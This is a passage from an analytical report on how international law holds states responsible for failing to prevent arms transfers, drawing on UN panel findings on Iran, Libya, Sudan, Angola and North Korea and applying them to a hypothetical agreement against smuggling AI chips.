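The request for that opinion began with Nauru, a small Pacific state that wanted to sponsor a mining company and feared the liability. The Chamber declined to create a lighter general standard for developing countries. If it had, companies could have registered wherever the rules were weakest. It did accept that some specific duties, such as the duty to apply precaution, may vary with a state's capabilities.

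In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice described the standard of due diligence as stringent because the threat is so serious. A state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction, although the companies' emissions are not acts of the state. The Court took differences in wealth and capability into account, but it did not accept limited means as a general exemption.

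An accuser would want to apply the same reasoning to AI chips. But the climate judges could rely on decades of assessments that governments had approved, and governments have no comparable agreement about how dangerous a hidden cluster of 2,048 chips would be. State C could therefore accept the principle and deny that the risk was high. The parties could avoid this argument by stating in the agreement that they regard undeclared clusters as a grave danger. The size of a shipment would also matter, because an official can reasonably spend less time on three servers than on 256.

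### Four questions for a transit state

An accuser can combine these elements into four questions: what the state knew or should have known, what it could do, what it did, and what it did after being notified. The last question is separate because notice changes the answers to the others. Once officials have a name and a flight number, they can no longer say they did not know, and a useful response often takes little effort.

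Suppose the servers travelled from State B to State C through an airport in State D, which is also a party to the agreement. Suppose also that the agreement requires each party to take reasonable steps to stop undeclared chips from crossing its territory. The 256 servers weigh about 130 kilograms each, or 33 tonnes in total. A month later, the monitoring body tells State D which freight forwarder handled the servers and warns that a second consignment is coming. State D might be a wealthy hub that handles 4 million tonnes of air cargo a year, or a poor country whose only cargo airport handles 20,000 tonnes.

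| Question | Wealthy hub | Poor hub |
|---|---|---|
| What did it know, or should it have known? | The load was 0.3 per cent of an average day's cargo and easy to miss, unless its software should have flagged the forwarder | The load was 60 per cent of an average day's cargo, so staff probably saw it, but they may not have known what it was |
| What could it do? | Search electronic manifests, scan crates, call in export-control specialists | Open crates and hold them; it has no database and no specialists |
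| What did it do before notice? | Ran its normal risk checks, which the forged papers passed | Checked the paperwork by hand |
| What should it do after notice? | Flag the forwarder at once, stop the second load, hand over its records | Hold that forwarder's crates, reply to the warning, ask for help |

Neither version of State D has clearly breached its duty over the first consignment. The wealthy hub would struggle to defend itself if its own system had already flagged the forwarder as suspicious and nobody had read the alert, because it has the staff to read alerts. The size of the load suggests that the poor hub knew something unusual was passing through, but its lack of expertise makes it less likely that anyone recognised the cargo.

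If the second consignment leaves the wealthy hub three weeks after the warning, under the same forwarder's name, a breach is hard to deny. Britain lost the *Alabama* case after a delay of five weeks, even though its officials had to judge the ship's purpose from hearsay. The poor hub would also be in breach if it did nothing, since locking a warehouse and answering a letter cost very little. But if the poor hub held the named forwarder's crates and the smugglers used another company whose papers raised no suspicion, it probably did what its means allowed. The wealthy hub might still be responsible on the same facts, because it could have compared the new company's address and bank details with the old one's.

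Smugglers would also notice the difference and have reason to send their cargo through the poorer airport. The Seabed Disputes Chamber had nearly the same worry about companies seeking out weak sponsoring states.

### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

A government could fairly object that it cannot know in advance how much effort will satisfy a tribunal judging with hindsight. History gives this objection some support. An older legal text, *Responsibility of states for damage caused in their territory*, describes the argument over the words "due diligence" in the Alabama case as the greatest effort of its kind in international procedure. The American side wanted diligence in proportion to the importance of the subject and the strength of the state, while the British side preferred the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The Seabed Disputes Chamber conceded some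 139 years later that the content of such duties is not easy to describe precisely.

Vague standards are also slow to apply. The Alabama award came ten years after the ship sailed, and Congo waited more than 22 years after filing its case before the court ordered payment. The 2,048 chips would reach the draft agreement's prohibited level of training in less than six days.

A treaty can specify the measures it expects states to take. Seabed law already combines a general duty of reasonable effort with more specific duties, such as making sure that a company carries out an environmental impact assessment. An AI agreement could likewise require parties to license importers, inspect every consignment above a stated size and answer the monitoring body's questions within ten days. Whether State D answered in time would then be a question of fact, which a tribunal could settle without deciding what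 counts as reasonable effort. Security Council resolutions can also impose duties of prevention, and a UN panel relied on such a resolution in its finding against Iran over missiles fired from Yemen.

Specific duties also allow a state to be held responsible earlier. Under the ordinary rule, which the International Court of Justice applied in the genocide case, a state breaches a duty to prevent something only once that thing happens. A country with no chip controls would therefore not be in breach until someone smuggled chips through it. If the agreement requires the controls themselves, the country is in breach once the deadline for adopting them passes.

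A list of measures cannot fully replace the general duty. Smugglers can read the treaty and work around the listed measures, and a government that wants the chips can comply on paper, as General Kazini did with his radio messages. State D could complete its list by inspecting every declared consignment and still fail to use due diligence if it left unopened a letter giving the address of the smugglers' warehouse.

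## How did the UN panel on Yemen get from missile debris to a finding against Iran?

In January 2018, five UN experts found that Iran had breached a duty to prevent the supply of missiles and drones used in Yemen's civil war, although they could not identify who had supplied them. The annexes to their 329-page report give enough of the evidence for a reader to check each step of the argument.

The Houthis are an armed movement from northern Yemen. Allied with forces loyal to a former president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, they captured the capital in September 2014 and seized power in January 2015. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing them that March. On 14 April 2015, the Security Council adopted resolution 2216, which placed an arms embargo on named leaders of both groups and anyone acting for them.

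### What paragraph 14 required

Paragraph 14 of the resolution requires every state to take "the necessary measures to prevent" anyone from supplying, selling or transferring arms to those people, directly or through others. The duty covers arms that leave or pass through the state's territory, that its nationals send, or that travel on its ships or aircraft.

Because the paragraph required states to prevent the supply of arms, and not only to refrain from supplying them, the panel did not have to identify the supplier or show, under the rules of attribution, that the supplier's conduct was Iran's. It still had to connect the weapons to Iran, show that they reached the Houthis after 14 April 2015, and find fault with Iran's efforts to stop the supply.

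### The wreckage in Riyadh

On the evening of 4 November 2017, parts of a ballistic missile landed inside the perimeter of Riyadh's main airport. The panel travelled there two weeks later to examine debris from four missiles fired between May and November (Himmiche, Rosenfeld Carvajal and colleagues, 2018, *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen*).

Saudi Arabia, a party to the war, had collected almost all of this debris and moved it to two military bases. As an independent check, the panel visited four places where pieces of the 4 November missile had landed and used their locations to work out its flight path. The path led back to the launch site in northern Yemen that Saudi Arabia had reported from its air-defence data. The panel could not verify the paths of the other missiles.

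The case against Iran rests on two of the four missiles, those of 22 July and 4 November, and mainly on the November one, which left the most complete wreckage. The panel concluded that the missile fired at Taif on 26 July was probably an old Scud-type missile, which Houthi engineers could have lightened with little or no outside help. It had too little time and access to reach a conclusion about the May missile.

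Both missiles had flown beyond the range of any that Yemen was known to own. Before the war, its army had Scud-Bs and 90 Hwasong-6s, a North Korean version of the Scud-C, with a maximum range of about 600 kilometres. Reducing their weight had extended that to about 670 kilometres. The July missile flew about 940 kilometres, and the November one flew either 937 or 1,043, depending on which launch data are right.

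The missiles also carried their oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, in a tank in front of the fuel tank. A Scud-C has the fuel tank in front. Himmiche and colleagues knew of only two missiles with the oxidiser in front, the obsolete Scud-A and Iran's Qiam-1. Like the Qiam-1, these missiles had nine valves where a Scud-C has four, a pipe for fuelling the missile while it lies flat, and no tail fins.

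Three castings from the steering system carried a logo similar to that of Shahid Bagheri Industries, an Iranian company. A circuit board was marked "SHIG", which the panel took to mean the Shahid Hemat Industrial Group. Both firms belong to the state-run Iranian Aerospace Industries Organization.

The missile differed from a standard Qiam-1, however. Its body was aluminium rather than steel, and it flew well beyond the Qiam-1's range of 750 to 800 kilometres. The crater at the airport suggested about 45 kilograms of explosive, whereas the Qiam-1 reportedly carries a 750-kilogram warhead. The panel concluded that the Qiam-1's designers had made a lighter version to increase its range. The Houthis call this version the Borkan-2H.

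The evidence supports that conclusion well for the missile's design but somewhat less well for its manufacture, since another country could in principle build a missile to an Iranian design. The markings strengthen the case for Iranian manufacture, but the panel had not settled what they meant. Iran had told the panel, in response to one tracing request, that the logo did not belong to the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group. The panel then asked about a company with a similar name and was still waiting for a reply when it published its report.

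### Dating the weapons' arrival

Any weapon delivered before 14 April 2015 would fall outside paragraph 14, so the panel had to rule out an earlier delivery of the missiles. It thought Iran would almost certainly not have given such a new weapon to Saleh, who was president until February 2012, and it found no evidence of a delivery under his successor. That left the nine weeks between the Houthis' seizure of power in January 2015 and the start of the bombing. The panel reasoned that if the Houthis had received the missiles then, they would have fired them in retaliation for the bombing, but the first flight beyond 600 kilometres came in October 2016 at the earliest.

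The welding supported a later delivery date. Each section of the missile had factory-quality welds, but somebody had joined the sections with crude welds and painted over the joints with a brush. On the July missile, which Saudi Arabia recovered from water, the crude welds had rusted and the factory welds had not. The panel inferred that smugglers had brought the missiles in as sections and that Houthi engineers had assembled them. A complete missile needs a crate 12 metres long, which coalition patrols might well notice, while the largest section fits in a crate of about 4 metres. Before the bombing began, the suppliers would have had less reason to ship the missiles in sections.

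The argument makes a later delivery likely, but the panel's "almost certainly" seems a little strong. The Houthis might have received sections early in 2015 but lacked the skill to assemble them until a year later. The panel reported only one date from the wreckage, 2009 on an electronic component, and it is consistent with either account.

The evidence for the drones is better. In November 2016, a truck was stopped near Ma'rib carrying parts for at least six Qasef-1 drones and some parts for up to 24 more. Himmiche and colleagues found the Qasef-1 virtually identical to the Ababil-T, a drone made by a state-owned Iranian company. They wrote to the makers of the components. A South Korean firm's servo, a small motor that moves a drone's control surfaces, had gone to a business called Tehran Hobby in mid-2015. The maker of a voltage converter had sold it to another Tehran company. From August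 2015, that company asked for delivery to Hong Kong and paid through a bank there.

This routine trace shows that these drones did not come from a stockpile that predated the embargo. The Iranian government may still not have known where the parts were going, since Tehran Hobby and the other buyer may have been ordinary businesses. The drone's design is a stronger link to the state.

The panel's evidence on the oxidiser tanks was the weakest. Forces from the United Arab Emirates captured two of them near Ma'rib in January 2017, in a load of industrial equipment. The tanks closely resembled those that Scud crews use in the field, and the panel compared them with one in Libya. The resemblance suggests what the tanks were for, but not where they came from. The panel linked them to Iran through other items in the load. Two of these were made in Iran, and foreign manufacturers had supplied three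 more to Iranian companies, one of them in May 2015.

| Item | Link to Iran | Evidence of arrival after the embargo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkan-2H missile | Layout shared with the Qiam-1; logo and circuit-board marking | No earlier period in which delivery was likely | No sales record for any part |
| Qasef-1 drone | Near-copy of a drone from a state-owned maker | Two components sold to Iranian buyers after the embargo began | The buyers may have been ordinary businesses |
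| Oxidiser tanks | Five other items in the same load | One of those items reached Iran in May 2015 | Nobody traced the tanks themselves |

### From unanswered questions to non-compliance

The panel had told the Security Council's sanctions committee much of this by 24 November 2017. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the panel had "no evidence as to the identity of the broker or supplier", though it had concluded that Iran made the missiles. It still had none in January 2018, but in the meantime it had put its questions to Iran.

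On 9 and 12 December, the panel asked Iran about the markings. On 15 December, it informed Iran of its finding on the missiles and again asked about any change of custody, meaning a sale or handover that would explain how the parts had left Iranian hands. Four days later, it sent a letter about the drones. Its argument about the missiles then ran as follows:

1. Iranian industry made the missile parts.
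2. The parts reached the Houthis after 14 April 2015.
3. Iran has given no information about any change of custody.
4. Iran therefore "failed to take the necessary measures to prevent" the transfer.

The panel reached the same conclusion of non-compliance about the tanks and the drones. A non-compliance finding means that a state has not met a duty, but not necessarily that it ordered the act.

The weakest step is inferring Iran's failure from its silence. A government that had sent the missiles would have good reason to say nothing, but Iranian officials might also have still been searching factory records, or have refused to help an inquiry that relied on debris from Saudi Arabia. Iran might also have sold the parts to a third country and kept quiet because saying so would have meant admitting that it had breached a separate UN ban on its arms exports, in force since 2007.

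Iran also had little time to respond. The panel gave its report to the sanctions committee on 9 January, 25 days after informing Iran of the missile finding and 21 days after writing about the drones. Its members visited Iran from 15 January, before the report went to the full Council. Unanswered letters were not unusual either. The panel was still waiting for replies to a quarter of its requests to governments, and the 12 states with replies outstanding included Australia, France and the United Kingdom. The panel itself stated that a request for information does not imply wrongdoing.

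In the panel's defence, private dealers can't order ballistic missiles as they can servos, and Iran was the only government that could check its factories' production records. These facts support the freer use of inference that the International Court of Justice allowed in the Corfu Channel case, especially as Iran would normally have closer control over a missile factory than Albania had over a stretch of sea. But the panel claimed only "a balance of verifiable evidence", which is a lower standard than the Court's requirement of no reasonable doubt.

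The panel never said what Iran should have done. It did not discuss Iran's export controls, the security of its factories or its checks on outgoing cargo. If "necessary measures" means reasonable efforts, as in a duty of due diligence, the panel needed to examine those efforts. Instead it inferred the failure from the outcome, as one would for an obligation of result. This may matter little for missile sections, which could hardly leave a state factory for a war zone unless officials sent them or controls were very poor. It matters more for a servo from a hobby shop, whose export an honest government could easily miss.

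### Iran's denial and Russia's veto

Iran replied to the findings in a letter on 22 January. It called the Saudi evidence fabricated and pointed out that Yemen had owned ballistic missiles before 2015, according to Davenport's *Russia Blocks Rebuke of Iran*. Iran rejected all the allegations in another letter on 21 February and said it had no policy of transferring arms to Yemen, as quoted by the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute.

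Yemen did have old missile stockpiles, but they don't explain the evidence, because the missiles it was known to own had a different layout and a much shorter range. Fabrication is harder to rule out completely, since Saudi Arabia controlled the debris and somebody could have added a logo. But faking the remains of a previously unknown aluminium missile and scattering them along a flight path would have been far harder. The Houthis themselves also released a video of a launch towards Riyadh in December.

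Russia and China made a different objection. They told the sanctions committee that the panel had no information on the weapons' chain of custody, according to *Yemen* (2018), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The United States answered that the debris showed Iranian manufacture, and that the panel could reasonably draw its conclusion given that Iran had not explained how the weapons reached the Houthis.

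The objection is accurate, since nobody had intercepted a missile section on the way to Yemen. The panel thought the parts had probably come by land through the eastern governorate of Mahrah, but it had no shipping document or witness that placed them there. Without that evidence, it could not have found that Iran supplied the missiles. The gap mattered less for a finding that Iran failed to prevent the supply, because the panel did not need to identify who carried the parts. But it did need to show that the parts had left Iran, or that Iranians had sent them, after the embargo began. The panel could only infer this, and a record of custody would have settled it.

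Britain drafted a resolution to renew the sanctions, and its language on Iran weakened during negotiations. According to Security Council Report, the first version condemned Iran's "violation" of the embargo and promised further measures. The Netherlands proposed replacing "violation" with the panel's own term, "non-compliance". The legal difference is small, because failing to meet a binding duty is a violation, but the new word implied less strongly that Iran had shipped the weapons. Britain later removed the condemnation. The final version only took note of the panel's findings "with particular concern" and no longer promised further measures.

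Russia vetoed the draft resolution on 26 February 2018. The record of the UN Security Council's *8190th meeting* (2018) shows eleven votes in favour, Russia and Bolivia against, and China and Kazakhstan abstaining. The Russian ambassador called the panel's conclusions unconfirmed and said that any text that might lead to enforcement must rest on verified facts. China's ambassador warned against drawing hasty conclusions without adequate evidence. The Council then unanimously adopted a Russian text that renewed the sanctions and the panel's mandate with only technical changes, so the Council neither endorsed nor rejected the finding.

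The panel had found only that Iran failed to prevent the transfer, but the American representative told the UN Security Council that the British draft "called out Iran for giving the Houthis the tools" to threaten their neighbours. In a joint statement the next day, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, and the United States (2018) kept closer to the report and referred to Iran "failing to prevent" the transfer. Even if a monitoring body words its findings as carefully as the panel did, it should expect governments to repeat them as an accusation of direct supply.

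### How later reports described Iran's role

A year later, *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (Himmiche, Rosenfeld Carvajal and colleagues, 2019) used softer language, and its summary does not repeat the finding of non-compliance. The summary says that the Houthis used complete or partly assembled weapons "supplied from abroad" in 2015 and 2016, but now relied more on high-value imported components, which they built into weapons locally. It names Iran only in connection with fuel. Front companies had loaded the fuel at Iranian ports under false documents, and its sale helped to finance the Houthi war effort.

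The change in supply made the 2018 reasoning harder to repeat. The design of a complete missile may point to one country's factories, but the design of a drone assembled in Yemen from commercial engines and electronics may not.

In its 2020 report, the panel noted that some Houthi weapons had technical characteristics similar to Iranian-made arms, without accusing anyone of sending them. In 2021, the panel reported growing evidence that individuals or entities in Iran were supplying weapons and components, but this left open whether they acted for the state.

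By 2024, the panel was naming the Quds Force, the foreign-operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, among those who had given the Houthis equipment and training. This is a more serious charge than the one in 2018, because the Quds Force is an organ of the Iranian state. If the evidence is sound, its deliveries are Iran's own acts, and no one needs to show that Iran should have prevented them.

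### A chip's origin points to a different state

The missile's origin counted against Iran because Iran was both its apparent maker and the country under suspicion. With AI chips, the maker is usually known and seldom the suspect. If inspectors find 2,048 H100s in State C's undeclared data centre, they know at once that Nvidia designed them, but that doesn't help them identify who diverted the chips.

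The panel's question about custody would also lead inspectors away from State C. State A could answer it immediately by showing the export licence and the invoice for the sale to State B. State B's register shows that the declared buyer took delivery, so State B would have to explain how the servers left. If it could not, the panel's reasoning would support a finding against State B, even if State C's defence ministry had ordered the chips and deceived everyone else involved.

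The drone components are a closer parallel to chips than the missile is. The panel traced the servo to Tehran Hobby, its last documented holder, and put its questions to Iran. It did not fault South Korea for the part. Iran was also the state the panel suspected of letting the drones leave, whereas in the chip example the last documented holder is in State B and the suspect may be State C.

The evidence against State C is the location of the chips, and the main question is what its officials knew about a building on their territory. The panel did not have to ask that about the missiles, because they had ended up with an armed movement and not with a recognised government. Paragraph 14 binds the states that weapons leave or pass through, so a copy of it in an AI agreement would not cover State C's receipt of the chips unless State C's own nationals, ships or aircraft had helped to bring them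 in.

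## How have other UN panels treated supplier, transit and importing states?

The Security Council's arms embargo on Libya uses much the same words as its embargo on the Houthis. Paragraph 9 of resolution 1970, adopted in 2011, requires all states to take "the necessary measures to prevent" the direct or indirect supply of arms to Libya. The Libya panel has nevertheless gone further than the Yemen panel, which in 2018 found only that Iran had failed to prevent a transfer. The Libya panel has said outright that certain governments shipped arms, and it has faulted others for not inspecting cargo or answering its letters. Panels on Sudan, Angola and North Korea have dealt with resold ammunition, suspect official certificates and a state-run smuggling ship.

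### What the Libya panel means by a violation

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011) بشأن ليبيا* (2026) defines the panel's two main terms. A violation occurs when someone physically transfers arms to Libya, or provides military training or support, without an exemption. Non-compliance means failing to take a step that a resolution calls for, such as inspecting a ship bound for Libya or giving the panel information. The panel also classes a transfer as non-compliance if it broke the embargo in substance but the responsible party could not reasonably have known that at the time.

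A finding of non-compliance can therefore mean much less in the Libya case than it did in the Iran case. The Libya panel's 2026 list includes Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States only because they did not give full information when asked. To interpret a finding that a state was "in non-compliance", a reader needs to know which duty the panel meant.

The Libya panel also finds companies and individuals in violation of paragraph 9, although the paragraph is addressed to states. This is legally untidy, but it lets the panel name a smuggler without deciding whether he worked for a government.

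### Governments that used their own ships and aircraft

In 2019 and 2020, Turkey supported Libya's internationally recognised government in Tripoli, while the United Arab Emirates and Russia supported Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) called the violations by states that directly backed either side "extensive, blatant and with complete disregard for the sanctions measures". It said these states controlled "the entire supply chain", which made the shipments harder to detect and stop.

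State control made the shipments harder to intercept but easier to attribute to a government. Turkey sent four frigates, air-defence guns, howitzers and military instructors. The UN panel on Libya listed Turkey as responsible, and it counted every flight of a military aircraft into Libya as a violation by the state that flew it. Armed forces are organs of the state, so attribution did not require proof that Turkey had instructed or controlled a private dealer.

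Merchant ships carried some of the Turkish cargo. On 10 June 2020, ships from Operation IRINI, the European Union's naval mission to enforce the embargo, tried three times to inspect the *Cirkin*, a freighter owned by one Turkish company and operated by another. Three Turkish frigates blocked them, and the frigates' crews said that the freighter was under their protection. The *Cirkin* docked at Misrata the next day and unloaded in secret while the port was closed to other commercial traffic. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found the two companies in violation and separately listed Turkey's own transfers. Because its navy had escorted the freighter, Turkey could hardly have claimed that the voyage was private business it knew nothing about.

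The panel applied the same reasoning to the United States over a single shipment. In May 2020, forces loyal to Tripoli captured a Russian-made Pantsir air-defence system from Haftar's side. The United States acquired it for study and flew it out of Libya. The embargo also forbids arms exports from Libya, so the panel found that the United States had violated it by moving the system on a US-flagged aircraft. On 1 July 2020, the panel had offered the United States a chance to respond. The reply came more than six months later and contained nothing relevant.

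Russia's case was more complicated because much of its support came through the Wagner group, a private military company. The panel held Russia responsible for MiG-29 and Su-24 combat aircraft, cargo flights, and a Pantsir system that a private military company operated. For some armoured vehicles, mines and an upgraded tank, it instead named a "Russian private military company". Its summary tables do not explain how it chose between the two. The choices are roughly what the rules of attribution would suggest, since a company might have bought its own vehicles but would have found it hard to obtain combat aircraft from anyone except a government.

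The panel gave little weight to where a weapon had been made. It identified two types of Iranian-made missile held by Tripoli's forces but did not name Iran as the supplier of either. It thought Turkey had very probably delivered one of the two types. In a note to its tables, the panel warned that a country of manufacture was not necessarily involved unless the panel listed it as responsible.

The panel took time to reach findings this firm. In 2019, it examined Chinese-made missiles fired from drones near Tripoli. According to Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report*, only China, Kazakhstan and the Emirates used that missile, and the panel was almost certain that neither China nor the maker had supplied it directly to Libya. That left Kazakhstan and the Emirates, which was already backing Haftar. But the panel wanted a document, so it reported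 only a "likely" non-compliance and wrote to China for information that might identify the supplier. In its 2021 report, it held the Emirates responsible for moving at least nine drones of the matching type from a Libyan airbase to Egypt.

### The armoured vehicles on the *Aya 1*

On 18 July 2025, Operation IRINI stopped the container ship *Aya 1* on its way from the Emirates to Benghazi, in the part of Libya that Haftar's forces control. The inspectors opened 6 of its 332 containers and found 12 military vehicles. Altogether, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya counted at least 240 embargoed vehicles on board, including 86 it identified as armoured.

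The private network was easy to identify. The panel concluded that the transfer went through a purpose-built channel controlled by Ahmed Alushibe, a Libyan businessman who lives in the United Arab Emirates and also holds a passport from Saint Kitts and Nevis. His company owned the ship, according to Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026). Alushibe told the newspaper that there were no weapons on board.

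Libya's defence ministry claimed 154 of the vehicles. It produced an end-user certificate, in which a buyer states who will use the goods. Prime Minister Abdulhamid Dabaiba had signed it as defence minister. The ministry also said the Council's sanctions committee had approved the shipment. IRINI released the ship on 1 August on condition that it unload in Tripoli, but it went to Misrata and Benghazi instead.

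The UN Panel of Experts on Libya checked these claims one by one:

- The exemption request was dated 29 July, 11 days after IRINI had stopped the ship, and the committee had not approved it.
- One of the two people who signed the certificate was not on the list of authorised signatories at the time.
- The shipping documents did not name the ministry as the recipient of any of the 154 vehicles.
- The certificate did not cover the 86 armoured vehicles, and 26 of those went to an armed group that the panel had previously accused of human rights abuses.

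A European Union spokesperson had told Il Foglio that the ship was allowed to continue under the exemptions to the embargo. The panel rejected that explanation and faulted IRINI for not carrying out its mandate.

All 86 armoured vehicles came ashore at Misrata, in the west, although the voyage is often described as a shipment of them to Benghazi. Only 31 of the other vehicles were unloaded at Benghazi. The panel saw the voyage as part of an arrangement, dating from 2022, in which Libya's two rival camps bought military equipment together. This let sellers supply both sides without appearing to favour either, and let Haftar's forces get equipment under cover of the recognised government.

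The panel did not find that the Emirates had supplied these vehicles. Its summary of responsibility for the whole reporting period lists the Emirates under two headings, failure to inspect cargo and failure to provide information, but ties neither entry to the *Aya 1*. It also names eleven companies based in the Emirates as violators, including a shipping company, car dealers and a shipyard. A note adds that listing a company's country does not imply that the state took part in the company's business.

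The panel did name an importing state, listing the forces of Libya's Government of National Unity as violators for buying arms. The clearest official link in the case is the prime minister's signature on the certificate, which was meant to make the shipment look lawful but also showed that he had wanted at least some of the vehicles. By contrast, the public account of the Emirates' role contains a port of departure, a group of private companies and a resident broker. That evidence supports a finding about inspection much better than one about supply.

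In May 2026 the barrister Maya Lester summarised the full report in *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*, which lists Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye as in breach of the embargo, along with Alushibe and two other individuals. It does not list the Emirates. The panel based its finding against Egypt on four military transport aircraft that carried Haftar's parachutists at a parade, which shows how little hardware a breach requires when a state acts openly.

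### Ammunition sold on against a promise

In November 2024, fighters allied with Sudan's army captured a convoy in Darfur that was carrying Bulgarian-made 81 mm mortar rounds to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group they were fighting. Any supply of arms to Darfur's warring parties breaches a UN embargo, so the Sudan panel asked Bulgaria to trace the rounds' markings. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Bulgaria told the panel it had licensed the rounds for export to the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and had never agreed to their re-export.

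The broadcaster France 24 had traced the sale to International Golden Group, an Emirati company that supplies military equipment. Arms buyers normally promise in an end-user certificate not to pass the goods on without the seller's consent, so if the buyer gave the rounds away, it broke that promise. But the rounds were captured five years after they were exported, and somebody else might have held them in the meantime. The Emirates denied arming the Rapid Support Forces, and in its report that April, the panel did not accuse the Emirates of supplying the rounds.

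The rounds might have come through Libya, for example. Middle East Eye, citing the 2026 Libya report, describes how a militia affiliated with Haftar's forces helped supply weapons to the Rapid Support Forces. A trace that ended in the Emirates in 2019 could not show whether the ammunition had gone directly to Sudan or to Haftar first.

The Libya panel had drawn a firmer conclusion from similar evidence. In its 2021 report, it listed the Emirates as responsible for Serbian-made 120 mm mortar rounds found with Haftar's forces, and noted that the manufacturer had confirmed selling them to the Emirates. The panel also had lot numbers for Bulgarian-made 120 mm rounds found with the other side, but named no state.

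The Serbian and Sudanese cases both ended with a sale to the Emirates, but only the Serbian case produced a finding, probably because of the surrounding evidence. By 2021 the Libya panel had also recorded Emirati transport aircraft, fighter jets and armoured vehicles on Haftar's side, so the Emirates were already an established supplier there. The Sudan panel had no comparable public findings to support the trace. Even so, its caution seems sounder, because the maker's confirmation does not prove who delivered a particular consignment, even when an established supplier is the likely source.

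### The presidents in the Angola report

The Security Council banned arms sales to UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, in 1993. In March 2000, a panel of experts named President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo and President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso among those who had helped UNITA evade the ban. No UN panel had accused serving heads of state so directly before. The panel's report is usually called the Fowler report, after Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee.

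The weapons came mainly from eastern Europe, and private brokers and air cargo companies arranged the deals. To buy them, the brokers needed end-user certificates from a government that was free to import arms. The panel concluded that Mobutu Sese Seko, the president of Zaire, provided such certificates until he lost power in 1997, and that Eyadéma of Togo provided them after that. Togo reportedly kept a share of each consignment as payment. According to the panel, Compaoré let weapons pass through Burkina Faso and gave UNITA's diamond dealers a safe place to do business.

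A trace of the weapons could not have shown any of this, because it would have ended at the Togolese certificate, with Togo as the apparent buyer. The panel learned more because former UNITA officers, including people who had worked on procurement, described meetings and payments. Their testimony linked the presidents personally to the trade, but it was open to doubt because defectors may want to please the government that now protects them.

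Togo and Burkina Faso denied the accusations. The Security Council set up a new body to continue the investigation and announced that it would consider action against states that had broken the sanctions. In December 2000, that body reported that most of the Togolese certificates used for Bulgarian weapons were forgeries, which weakened the documentary evidence against Togo's government. The Council never imposed sanctions on either country over the accusations.

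The forgeries are the most useful part of the case for a monitoring body, because an official document is strong evidence against a state only if the state issued it. To check this, investigators would have to ask the supposed signatory whether they signed the certificate, compare it with genuine ones and find out how the broker obtained it. Even with a forged certificate, Togo's government might still be at fault if officials had allowed the weapons to land.

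### A North Korean ship and its paymaster

In July 2013, Panama stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean freighter travelling from Cuba. Inspectors found two MiG-21 fighters, parts of anti-aircraft missile systems and other military equipment under more than 200,000 bags of sugar. Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean state shipping company, operated the vessel and directed the effort to hide the cargo.

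The company paid the ship's Panama Canal fees through Chinpo Shipping, a private firm in Singapore. Chinpo had long done business with North Korea and shared an address with the North Korean embassy. Someone who examined only the payment would have seen a Singaporean company paying an ordinary bill.

Cuba and North Korea did not deny arranging the shipment. Cuba said that the weapons were obsolete and that North Korea would repair and return them. The North Korea panel concluded in 2014 that both the shipment and the underlying transaction between the two governments violated the sanctions. The repair contract was no defence, because the sanctions also prohibited North Korea from providing weapons maintenance. The elaborate concealment made Cuba's account of a routine repair harder to believe.

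This case was much easier than most because both governments had admitted the deal, so the panel did not have to work out whether Chinpo's conduct counted as North Korea's. Singapore, where the private firm was based, prosecuted it. A court fined Chinpo in 2016, but an appeal court later overturned its conviction for breaking the North Korea sanctions, leaving only a conviction for running an unlicensed money-transfer business. Because Singapore's government had acted against the firm, the paymaster's location was little evidence of the government's own good or bad faith.

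### States that looked away

Transit states seldom buy or sell the cargo, so panels usually judge them by whether they inspected it. In 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya found Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates in non-compliance because they had not inspected suspicious ships or aircraft that started in or crossed their territory. The Security Council had asked states to inspect cargo if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The panel reasoned that extensive press coverage and its own letters had given these states such grounds.

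The argument about notice is strong, but the legal duty was weaker because, by the panel's description, the Council had only "urged" states to inspect. A government could reasonably answer that it had declined a request and had not broken a binding rule.

The Libya panel made a separate finding that Jordan, Turkey and the Emirates had repeatedly failed to comply with a resolution on cooperation, because they had not answered its questions about arms trafficking or had answered without detail. The Yemen panel had instead relied partly on Iran's silence in 2018 to conclude that Iran had failed to stop the missiles. The Libya panel's approach is cleaner, because a state can be at fault for not replying even if the reply would have cleared it.

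The UN Panel of Experts on Libya recorded a seizure by Spain, a transit state, as enforcement. Spain was not at fault for the shipment coming within reach of its ports. On 27 August 2025, Spanish authorities stopped the *Lila Mumbai*, which was sailing from the Emirates to Benghazi, as the ship approached Ceuta for supplies. They unloaded ten boats, including two fast patrol boats and six interceptors with mountings for weapons. The panel found that delivering the boats would have broken the embargo, and it traced the shipment to a network that had already sent boats to Libya.

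In 2025, the Yemen panel criticized how states followed up on seizures. According to the Sana'a Center's *UNSC Considers PoE Report Findings Ahead of Yemen Sanctions Vote*, the panel acknowledged that states had ways to detect and prevent illicit transfers but said it had received no information about investigations. It blamed an "absence of visible deterrence measures" for continuing violations and wanted states to name the violators. It also said that Djibouti and other countries should have notified the sanctions committee of inspections that led to seizures. The resolution on Yemen obliges states to give this notice.

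The Yemen panel criticised states in general over investigations, and was badly placed to be more specific. By mid-August 2025, 55 of the 87 letters it had sent were still unanswered. Its four members' contracts had begun only in April, and the UN had not yet appointed an arms expert. Some governments may have investigated and kept the results to themselves, as police often do before a trial. Others may have counted the seized weapons and investigated no further. The panel could not tell which governments had investigated, and smugglers would be equally unsure whether anyone was looking for them.

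### From "diverted" to "the state did it"

| Case | Strongest link to a government | What the panel concluded | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
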